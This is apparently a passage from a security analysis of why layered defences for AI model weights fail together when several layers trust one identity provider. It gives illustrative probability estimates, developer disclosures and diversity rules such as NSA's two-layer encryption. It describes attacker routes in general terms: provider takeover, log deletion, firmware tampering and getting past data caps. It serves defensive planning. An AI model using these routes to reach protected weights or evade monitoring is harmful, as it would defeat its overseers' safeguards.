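An analyst who includes the identity provider can still understate the joint failure probability by a factor of 4.5. In a Bayesian network, the provider should have a separate state for each depth of compromise, and each control's probability table should have a row for each state. The analyst can also include movement between depths, such as the step from administrator to signing key in the SolarWinds intrusions.

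The rarest states are likely to matter most. In the example, signing keys account for a tenth of compromises but 92% of those in which all three controls fail. After SolarWinds, NDTV reported Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, as saying that cloud companies might be neglecting "high impact, low probability failures in systems at the root of their security model".

### Why published incidents are a biased sample

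An intrusion enters the record only if somebody notices it. Without the State Department's alert rule, the theft of Microsoft's key might have stayed hidden much longer, and reading data through the Entra ID flaw would have left customers nothing to find. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, especially at the deeper levels. When a US senator asked why Microsoft hadn't warned the government about forged tokens before SolarWinds, a company lobbyist replied that the technique "had never been used in an actual attack" (Claims Journal, 2021), which at best meant that nobody had detected such an attack.

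Investigators also see only part of an attack. Microsoft could observe the SolarWinds attackers when they moved into its cloud, but not when they stayed on a victim's own servers or used another company's cloud. Smith warned that focusing on the victims Microsoft had identified would create a "selection bias". His 15% figure for forged tokens covers only those victims.

Victims then decide whether to publish, and a company whose defenses worked has more reason to do so. BeyondTrust and Cloudflare both sell security products, and both credit their own products with stopping the intruder. Their accounts may still be accurate, and Cloudflare's is unusually frank about its mistakes. There is also a bias toward reporting failures, because wiped devices and stolen customer data are hard to hide, while a company that stops an intruder in the first minute may see nothing worth reporting.

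These biases can change an estimate substantially. Suppose that identity providers' customers suffer 100 compromises, and that their other layers hold in 60 and fail in 40. If half of the companies whose layers held publish an account, and a quarter of those whose layers failed do, the public record contains 30 successes and 10 failures. An analyst would estimate the conditional failure probability at 25% instead of 40%. If only a tenth of the successes become public, along with half of the failures, the estimate rises to 77%. The published cases alone do not show which situation applies.

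Early accounts also tend to understate the damage. Okta first reported that the intruder had taken files from fewer than 1% of its customers. Six weeks later, it added that the intruder had also stolen the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of its key. It realized soon afterward that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024. An analyst who codes incidents from the first news reports will record too many layers as having held.

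Some flaws in cloud providers' systems may never be made public. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that providers don't always disclose a flaw if they can fix it without any action by customers. Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw on its own servers and did disclose it, but nobody outside the providers knows how many similar flaws have gone unreported.

Finally, the average customer's risk understates the risk to an attractive target. The intruder at Okta took over sessions at 5 of more than 18,000 customers, or about 0.03%. The three that have come forward are a password manager, a security vendor and a company that carries a large amount of internet traffic. Similarly, the group that stole Microsoft's key read the email of officials who dealt with China. Attackers with more access than they can use choose the most valuable victims, so an AI developer with model weights worth stealing should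 assume that its chance of being among them is much higher than 0.03%.

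## A worked estimate for an AI developer's layered defenses

An AI developer that assumes its layers of defense fail independently will overstate its protection. The size of the error depends largely on how many layers rely on the same identity provider. Developers have published some of the structure of their defenses but no failure rates, so an outsider can learn from the public record only which controls exist and which of them probably share a login system. The failure rates in an outsider's estimate therefore have to be illustrative.

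### What developers have published

The main public framework for protecting model weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organization, which drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Two of the categories directly concern identity. One covers stealing, guessing or extending existing credentials, and the other covers undermining the access control system itself, for instance through a flaw in its code. RAND then rated how feasible each method is for each of five classes of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5.

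These ratings are separate estimates, and multiplying them would be a mistake. They assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. They also count a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needs several other methods. RAND acknowledges that rating methods in isolation misses attackers' ability to string them together. It allowed for this only through the experts' judgment, when it defined five security levels developers could aim for.

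Developers do not announce which level they have reached. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on the highest level, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading developers were between the second and third levels. The third level is meant to stop organized criminals and some insiders, but not a government that has made the developer a priority target.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added before releasing Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also lists single sign-on, network segmentation, central logging with automated alerts, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company calls these limits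 preliminary but expects them eventually to make theft very difficult "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise".

OpenAI's 2024 description of its research systems, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect". According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the design used Microsoft's Entra ID both to check logins and to detect unusual activity. It also segregated networks, used a tool to give researchers temporary access, and required several people to approve infrastructure changes.

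OpenAI has since changed its defenses a good deal, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (access that an account holds all the time). It also redesigned its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's definition of defense in depth, but its main purpose is to contain AI models that run code, and OpenAI does not discuss what would happen if someone took over an administrator's account.

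OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds that the company encrypts the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) and has dedicated measures to detect and limit their theft. Encryption gives limited protection against an intruder who controls accounts with the necessary access. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that the company has to decrypt weights to use them, so an intruder who compromises the systems that run a model may be able to take them.

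### Which controls may share an identity provider

| Control | What is public | Probable link to the identity provider |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Anthropic uses single sign-on with hardware keys; Maginative reports that OpenAI used Entra ID in 2024 | Direct |
| Two-person approval | Both companies use it | Strong if the approval tool recognizes people by their ordinary accounts |
| Segmentation | Both companies use it | Depends on how administrators log in to change network rules |
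| Detection | OpenAI took some of its detection from Entra ID in 2024; Anthropic collects logs centrally | Partial |
| Outbound data cap | Anthropic limits bandwidth; OpenAI restricts outgoing traffic | Unknown, since neither company says who can change the limits |

Only the first link is certain. The others are inferred from how companies usually build such controls, and OpenAI does not name its identity provider in either of its 2026 descriptions. Anthropic's description is also 18 months old. An estimate should therefore show how the result changes as more of these links are assumed to exist.

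### The estimate with a separate data cap

Suppose an attacker must get through five layers to steal the model's weights. The login layer fails if the attacker can act as a legitimate user, and the approval layer fails if the attacker gets a request for access approved. Segmentation fails if the attacker reaches the part of the network that holds the weights. Detection fails if nobody notices the intruder before copying starts, and the data cap fails if a complete copy gets out. In 2% of campaigns, the attacker takes over the identity provider. All the percentages are illustrative.

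| Layer fails | Identity intact | Identity compromised | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 100% | 21.6% |
| Two-person approval | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Segmentation | 20% | 80% | 21.2% |
| Detection | 30% | 60% | 30.6% |
| Outbound data cap | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All five | 0.006% | 2.16% | 0.049% |

The last column contains the marginal failure probabilities, apart from its bottom row, which is the joint failure probability:

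P(all five fail) = 0.98 × (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05) + 0.02 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.049%

Multiplying the five marginals gives 0.0081%, so the overstatement factor is 6. If the developer faces 20 independent campaigns a year, the yearly chance of theft is about 1%, but the product rule gives 0.16%.

About 88% of the risk comes from campaigns in which attackers take over the identity provider, although this happens in only one campaign in 50. Halving the everyday failure rate of the login check, from 20% to 10%, therefore lowers the chance of theft by only 6%, while the product rule predicts a 45% drop.

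### A data cap on the same console

The data cap limits the damage in this estimate because it works equally well whether or not an intruder controls the identity provider. Suppose instead that administrators set the cap from a console that accepts the provider's tokens, and that an intruder who controls the provider gets past the cap 70% of the time. The cap's marginal failure probability rises only from 5% to 6.3%, but the chance of theft per campaign rises from 0.049% to 0.61% and the overstatement factor from 6 to 60. Cases where the intruder controls the identity provider now account for 99% of the risk. With 20 independent campaigns a year, the yearly chance of theft is more than 11%.

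Testing the cap under ordinary conditions would barely distinguish these two designs. The developer would have to test the cap against an intruder who already controls the administrators' accounts.

Even a cap on upload speed that no intruder can change may depend indirectly on the identity provider. The cap delays the theft, which helps only if somebody notices in time. According to RAND, the weights of leading models reach terabytes in size. If the weights take up 3 terabytes and an intruder can send out 100 gigabytes a day, copying them takes 30 days. If defenders need 10 days on average to notice the traffic, Lohn's formula gives the intruder a 5% chance of finishing undetected.

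Suppose an intruder who controls the identity provider can delete or alter some logs, so that defenders take 30 days on average to detect the intruder. The intruder then finishes copying the weights 37% of the time without changing the cap. Using 37% instead of 5% for campaigns with a compromised provider gives a 0.32% chance of theft and an overstatement factor of 35. A developer therefore has to ask who can change its cap and whose logs would reveal slow copying of the weights.

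### The argument in four premises

The case that developers overstate their protection rests on four premises:

1. The developer estimates how often each layer fails separately, and multiplies the results.
2. Several of the layers trust the same identity provider.
3. An attacker can take over that provider.
4. The layers that trust the provider then become much more likely to fail.

If all four conditions hold and nothing offsets their effect, the developer's estimate of the chance of theft is too low. The size of the error depends on the numbers behind the last three conditions.

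### Separate estimates and red-team results

There is little public evidence that developers multiply separate estimates. RAND rated methods of attack one at a time, and some published attack models multiply the steps of an intrusion, but no leading developer appears to have published such a calculation for the theft of its own model weights. A developer that never multiplies can still assume independence informally, if it counts five layers and concludes that theft would require five unrelated failures.

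A security team could object that its failure rates already include shared failures because they come from red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers try to break into the real systems. Whether the rates include shared failures depends on what the team counts. Anthropic reports that it uses these exercises to find weaknesses in its controls.

If the developer counts how often each layer fails across all exercises, it gets the marginals in the last column of the table. These include shared failures. For example, two-person approval fails in 11.6% of campaigns instead of 10% because some intruders control identity. But multiplying the marginals raises the estimate only from 0.006% to 0.0081%, because multiplication treats the layers' failures as independent, even though the shared ones happen in the same campaigns.

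The team could instead count how often each layer fails in the exercises that have already beaten the earlier layers. In the original estimate, with the separate data cap, it would find rates of 21.6%, 17.4%, 48.7%, 53.6% and 5%. By the chain rule, multiplying these gives the correct 0.049%, so the objection is right in this case.

The estimate is also right if the team counts the exercises that end in theft, but a developer can't run enough of them. It would need about 6,100 exercises without a theft to be 95% confident that the true chance is below 0.049%. If takeovers of the identity provider happen in 2% of campaigns, a more realistic program of 20 exercises has a 67% chance of including none. It would also include none if the rules of the exercise forbid attacks on the provider. In either case, the team would measure only the 0.006% chance of theft that applies when the provider has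 not been taken over.

Exercises that begin with the testers in control of a copy of the provider avoid this problem. Ten such exercises can reveal the more dangerous design fairly reliably, because they have a 97% chance of producing at least one theft when the data cap is on the shared console, compared with 20% when the cap is separate.

### How many layers trust one provider

Single sign-on almost certainly makes some of the layers depend on each other, but the extent is less clear. The table keeps the same failure rates and makes one more layer dependent at a time. The remaining layers fail at their everyday rates in every campaign.

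| Layers that trust the identity provider | All five fail | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|
| Login only | 0.0065% | 1.0 |
| Login and approval | 0.011% | 1.5 |
| Login, approval and segmentation | 0.027% | 3.4 |
| All except the data cap | 0.049% | 6.0 |
| All five | 0.61% | 60 |

If only the login check trusts the provider, no other control can fail along with it, and the product rule is correct. If two-person approval also trusts the provider, the factor rises to only 1.5. So a critic who accepts that logins and approvals share a provider, but doubts that the other controls do, can reasonably consider the problem minor.

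The last layer, the data cap, makes the largest difference because it was the most reliable. Losing control of the identity provider makes the cap 14 times as likely to fail, compared with 4 times for segmentation and twice for detection. A developer that wants to know its own factor should therefore start by checking whether its strongest control relies on the identity provider.

### How often attackers take over the provider

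Attackers have taken over identity systems through stolen sessions, administrators' accounts, support staff and signing keys, so the premise that the identity provider can be compromised is well supported. The 2% estimate is not well supported, because no published record counts all the campaigns against AI developers or the share in which an attacker gained control of the identity provider.

| Identity compromised in | All five fail, separate cap | Factor | Share of risk through identity | All five fail, cap on the console | Factor |
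|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of campaigns | 0.008% | 1.3 | 26% | 0.036% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.017% | 2.6 | 64% | 0.16% | 23 |
| 2% | 0.049% | 6.0 | 88% | 0.61% | 60 |
| 5% | 0.11% | 9.3 | 95% | 1.5% | 76 |
| 10% | 0.22% | 10 | 98% | 3.0% | 61 |

As with the share of skilled attackers, the overstatement factor eventually falls as takeovers become common, while the chance of theft keeps rising.

Judging whether attackers take over the provider more or less often than a given threshold may be easier than choosing an exact rate. With the separate cap, identity accounts for more than half of the risk if they take it over in more than about one campaign in 360. With the cap on the shared console, the threshold is about one in 5,000. A security team that can't defend an estimate of 2% might still be confident that the true rate is above one in 5,000.

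The estimate also depends on which attackers it covers. Anthropic's 2025 standard aims to stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target the company, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. State-backed groups carried out the best-known thefts of signing keys, so a developer testing itself against such a standard could reasonably use a lower rate of takeover, but it could not then present the result as its overall chance of theft.

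### Partial compromise

The estimate assumes that every identity compromise has a 90% chance of defeating two-person approval, which is too pessimistic if most compromises give the intruder only one employee's session.

Suppose that nine out of ten compromises involve a single session. In those cases, login still fails every time, but approval fails only 10% of the time, segmentation 30% and detection 40%, while the data cap stays at 5%. The remaining tenth are deep compromises with the original failure rates. The chance of theft then falls from 0.049% to 0.011%, and the overstatement factor falls from 6 to 1.7. For a developer with an independent data cap, accounting for partial compromise removes most of the overstatement.

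With the cap on the shared console, the chance of theft falls from 0.61% to 0.067%, and the factor falls from 60 to about 10. Deep compromises now happen in only one campaign in 500 but still account for 90% of the risk. The objection is right that the original estimate is too high under these assumptions, but a tenfold error remains when the last layer shares the provider.

Partial compromise can also raise the estimate if the original rates are averages over deep and shallow compromises. Suppose that in half of all compromises the intruder always gets past approval, segmentation and the cap, and gets past detection 90% of the time. In the other half, approval fails 80% of the time, segmentation 60%, detection 30% and the cap 40%. The averages are the same 90%, 80%, 60% and 70% as before, but the chance of theft is 0.96% instead of 0.61%. Anyone who supplies these rates therefore has to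 say whether they describe a typical compromise, the worst kind or an average of all kinds.

### Common causes outside the estimate

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently once we know whether identity is intact. Differences in attackers' skill are the most obvious reason to doubt this. Suppose that, when identity is intact, one attacker in ten is three times as likely as average to beat each layer, and the others are just enough less likely to keep the averages the same. The chance that all five layers fail with identity intact then rises from 0.006% to 0.15%. With the separate data cap, the overall chance of theft becomes 0.19% and the overstatement factor becomes 23.

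The identity provider's share of the risk falls from 88% to 23%, although the provider is as dangerous as before. The share was 88% because the model included only one common cause. A developer that took that figure as proof that nearly all of its effort should go into identity could neglect its layers' ability to stop a very capable attacker who never touches the provider.

Insiders are another common cause of correlated failure. An employee with legitimate access has already passed the login check and may work inside the protected part of the network, and so can defeat several layers without compromising identity. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

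The estimate also covers only one copy of the weights. Developers run models on partners' systems too, and Anthropic requires those partners to have equivalent controls. Separate identity providers keep one takeover from exposing every environment, but an attacker needs only one copy. If the weights sit in three environments, each with its own provider and a 0.049% chance of theft per campaign, an attacker who tries all three has about a 0.15% chance of stealing them, assuming the environments fail independently.

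### Estimating without published inputs

Nobody outside a developer can check these inputs, and the developer has some good reasons for keeping them private. OpenAI says its public account of its safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. An overstatement factor of 6 or 60 for any real company is made up, in the sense that different plausible inputs give factors from 1.3 to 76 in the table of takeover rates alone.

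Some conclusions depend much less on the inputs. In every row of that table, moving the data cap from the shared console to a system that an intruder in the identity provider can't reach cuts the chance of theft by a factor of 4 to 14. The factor is 6 in the first example of partial compromise and 4 in the example with skilled attackers. A developer can therefore conclude that the change is valuable without knowing whether the true chance of theft is 0.01% or 1%. If the separate cap still depends on logs that the intruder can alter, the chance of theft falls only by about half, from 0.61% to 0.32%.

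The most useful missing input may be what an administrator of the identity provider can do, which is a fact about the design rather than a probability. The developer is near the bottom of the table of dependent layers if that administrator can change the data cap, approve access to the weights and delete the logs, and near the top if the administrator can do none of these things. A developer could let an outside auditor check this without publishing the answer. Anthropic reports that outside auditors have reviewed its design for these controls and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't say whether they examined what a single administrator could do.

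## Making layers fail independently

Once a company knows which causes of failure its layers share, it can try to remove some of those causes. The most familiar way is to buy the layers from different makers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't also let an attacker through the other.

### The NSA's two-layer rule

The NSA lets US government agencies protect classified data with commercial products, provided they use two independent layers of encryption. For data traveling between sites, one device encrypts the data and a second encrypts the result, so someone tapping the line has to break both layers. The aim is to prevent an attacker from doing so by exploiting a single piece of encryption software or hardware, according to NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Threat Prevention*. The current approved design for such links dates from March 27, 2026, according to NSA's *Capability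 Packages*.

The two layers once had to come from different manufacturers. One manufacturer may now supply both if it convinces the NSA that the products are independent. It must document what the products have in common in their encryption hardware, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and development teams, and how it keeps supply-chain risk no greater than with two manufacturers. The two code bases must also differ significantly. The NSA's *CSfC Components List* included this exception by December 2020. By January 2025, the list included one approved pair each from Curtiss-Wright, Samsung and Galleon. All three pairs protect stored data.

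These conditions test for shared causes more directly than a manufacturer's name does. Under the rule, products from two manufacturers still count as independent even if both contain the same library. The design for a particular use may add further conditions. A company outside government could ask both of its vendors the NSA's questions.

Some shared causes of failure remain even when different companies make the two layers. Both layers use the same approved encryption algorithm, AES-256, so a mathematical break would open both. The NSA also warns about dishonest insiders, subcontracted parts whose origin is hard to trace, and integrators, the firms that assemble a system and may have access to every component. If each layer fails independently in 5% of campaigns, both fail in 0.25%. A 0.5% chance that the integrator has left a way through both layers would triple that to 0.75%. The NSA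 suggests using several integrators so that none has access to everything.

The agency gives similar advice about firewalls in its March 2022 guide to network security (NSA, 2022). Nextgov's *NSA Stresses Vendor Diversification in Guidance on Network Segmentation* quotes the guide's recommendation that each layer of firewalls come from a different vendor, so that an attacker can't get through them all with "the same unpatched vulnerability". Using different vendors removes only part of the dependence between layers, as the NSS Labs tests showed.

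### The SL5 draft standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes diversity in its catalog of security controls as SC-29, "heterogeneity". An organization applies the control by using diverse technologies for the components it chooses. NIST expects diversity to limit the damage from a flaw in any one technology, including one planted in the supply chain, but warns that the added complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations.

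*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts SC-29 and other NIST controls for AI developers. It is version 0.1 of a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels by 2028 or 2029. Attackers at that level are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that developers must plan long in advance, such as buildings and chips.

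| Measure | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors from different suppliers | A flaw in one supplier's product | Algorithms, parts both suppliers buy, staff who configure both |
| Isolated enclaves for weights | Open network access from research machines to the weights | Chips and firmware, whoever approves code for the enclaves |
| Dual authorization | One dishonest or compromised person | Vetting, and the login system if approvals rely on accounts |
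| Physical cap on outgoing data | Remote takeover of accounts or software | Physical transfers, people who can reach the hardware |

The developer's protected network has no connection to outside networks but may span several sites. Every link between sites needs at least two encryptors in series from different suppliers. The encryptors are the only component to which the draft applies SC-29. For other critical components, it recommends diverse suppliers "where feasible". Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against a hostile government.

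The weights sit in enclaves inside this network. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network connection to the others. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves. Researchers and AI models run experiments outside them, so an intruder who takes over an experiment must still cross a guarded boundary to reach the weights.

AI accelerators, the specialized processors that run the models, are harder to diversify. They are supposed to protect the weights even if an intruder controls the host computer, by blocking the host from their memory, proving which software they are running, and encrypting data before it leaves the chip. All three protections depend on the accelerator's firmware. If each fails in 5% of campaigns, the product rule gives a 0.0125% chance that all three fail. But if an attacker can defeat all three by altering the firmware in one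 campaign in 1,000, the chance is about 0.11%, nine times as high, even if each protection's overall failure rate is still 5%. Separate enclaves with the same accelerators share this risk.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators also relies on a protected area of the host's processor. A flaw in that area could defeat the isolation, which is meant to hold even when the host fails.

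### Approvals and the physical cap

Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. The draft allows developers to enforce this with either an approval workflow or split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic secret and neither part works alone. Split knowledge makes the two approvals much less dependent on each other, because an intruder who controls the identity provider may be able to create both of the accounts that a workflow requires, but can't create the missing half of a secret. Split knowledge loses this advantage if both halves are on computers that the same administrator can read.

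At least one of the two approvers must be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Only custodians may enter the secure areas unescorted, and they escort everyone else. They are therefore a shared cause of failure for the physical and digital controls. Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting inherently limited and suggest that developers may need the government's help. A second approver protects against a single custodian recruited by a foreign agency, but less well against an agency that has learned how to get people through the vetting.

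The cap on outgoing data depends least on the other controls. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues intend this to prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". Three terabytes of weights would take more than eight years to leave at 1 gigabyte a day. A stolen login can't speed this up if changing the limit requires physical access to the hardware.

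The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the enclave's normal output. If the enclave has to send out 100 gigabytes of results a day, the cap can't be lower than that, and an intruder could extract the weights in 30 days. An intruder who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs only a quarter of the time. The draft suggests reducing the output by summarizing results inside the enclave or removing the model's reasoning from its answers, but it doesn't set a specific limit.

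The cap also leaves two gaps. First, larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media, so someone who can get a shipment approved can avoid the cap. Protection then depends on the approvers and the encryption keys. Second, some secrets are small enough that the cap barely delays them. A 10-megabyte file describing a new training method would pass through a cap of 1 gigabyte a day in about 15 minutes.

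### When a second product adds risk

Suppose two firewalls in series each fail in 5% of campaigns. The benefit of making them different depends on how many of their failures had a shared cause:

| Share of each firewall's failures that are shared | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 0% | 0.25% |

A second vendor can therefore be very useful even if the two products still share some flaws. Reducing the shared portion from 100% to 10% makes a joint failure about one-seventh as likely.

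Using different products increases the risk if each one offers a way in. A company might have one remote-access server for staff and another for contractors, both leading to the same network. Suppose each server can be breached in 5% of campaigns. If the servers are identical and share every flaw, an attacker gets in during 5% of campaigns. If they come from different vendors and fail independently, an attacker gets in during 9.75%. The company would be safer with a single well-maintained product, or with one server instead of two.

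Some security products both reduce risk and add to it. A second endpoint agent adds a layer against malware, but also another console that an intruder could take over. The company benefits only if running both agents improves detection enough to reduce risk by more than the second console adds.

Adding a second layer can also make a system less reliable. An encryptor that blocks all traffic when it breaks is safe against spying, but if two are connected in series, a failure in either one cuts the link. If each is independently out of service 1% of the time, the link is down about 2% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such encryptors as an unsolved problem.

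The easiest way to assess NIST's warning about mistakes is to calculate how many would cancel the benefit of diversity. If the staff's unfamiliarity with a second product raises each firewall's failure rate from 5% to 7%, but the failures are independent, both fail in 0.49% of campaigns, still far below the 5% for a pair that shares every flaw. An error that opens both firewalls is more serious. If the original pair shared every flaw, such errors would have to occur in nearly 5% of campaigns to cancel the benefit. If the original pair shared only 10% of its failures, one such error in about 220 campaigns would be enough. A company with two fairly independent products should therefore be reluctant to replace one of them just to have a different brand.

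### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends on which shared cause is most likely. Suppose two firewalls from the same maker protect a sensitive system, and administrators manage both through the company's identity provider. An attacker who takes over the provider, or has an exploit for a flaw in the maker's code, can open both. Each firewall also fails for reasons of its own in 4% of campaigns. The table gives the chance that the attacker gets through every layer, for two sets of illustrative rates:

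| Change | Exploit in 1% of campaigns, takeover in 2% | Exploit in 2%, takeover in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Second vendor | 2.2% | 0.85% |
| Separate identity system for one firewall | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Both changes | 0.47% | 0.41% |
| Third control that trusts the same provider | 2.1% | 0.71% |
| Third control that trusts no identity | 0.31% | 0.26% |

(The second vendor's product and the separate identity system have the same rates as the originals but fail independently of them. The third control fails in 10% of campaigns for its own reasons.)

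Separating the identity systems helps more than changing vendors if takeovers are more common than exploits, and less if exploits are more common. The third control has the same everyday failure rate in both of its rows, but in the first column it cuts the risk tenfold if it doesn't rely on any identity and by only a third if an intruder in the identity provider can switch it off. Moving the data cap off the shared console made such a difference in the developer model for the same reason.

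A company that can limit the harm physically should usually do that first. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a highly skilled attacker as much as an ordinary one, whereas a skilled attacker may well get past two firewalls from different vendors. But such controls exist for only a few kinds of harm. A limit on volume can't protect a short file, and a control that ignores identity can't restrict the file to certain employees.

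For those assets, a separate identity system is often the better investment, but only if it is separate in practice. It needs its own administrator accounts and workstations, and it must not accept logins or password resets from the main provider. Two customer accounts with the same cloud provider are not enough, because a flaw like the one in Entra ID in 2025 could expose both. The company also has to close the old route to the assets, or the second system only gives attackers another way in. Running a second system for every employee would be expensive and leave more forgotten accounts, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few people who work with the most sensitive assets.

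A second vendor makes the most sense where an attacker has to get through two copies of the same code, as with the two firewalls, and the staff can maintain both products properly. If one administrator account can reconfigure both, the company should fix that before paying for the second vendor.
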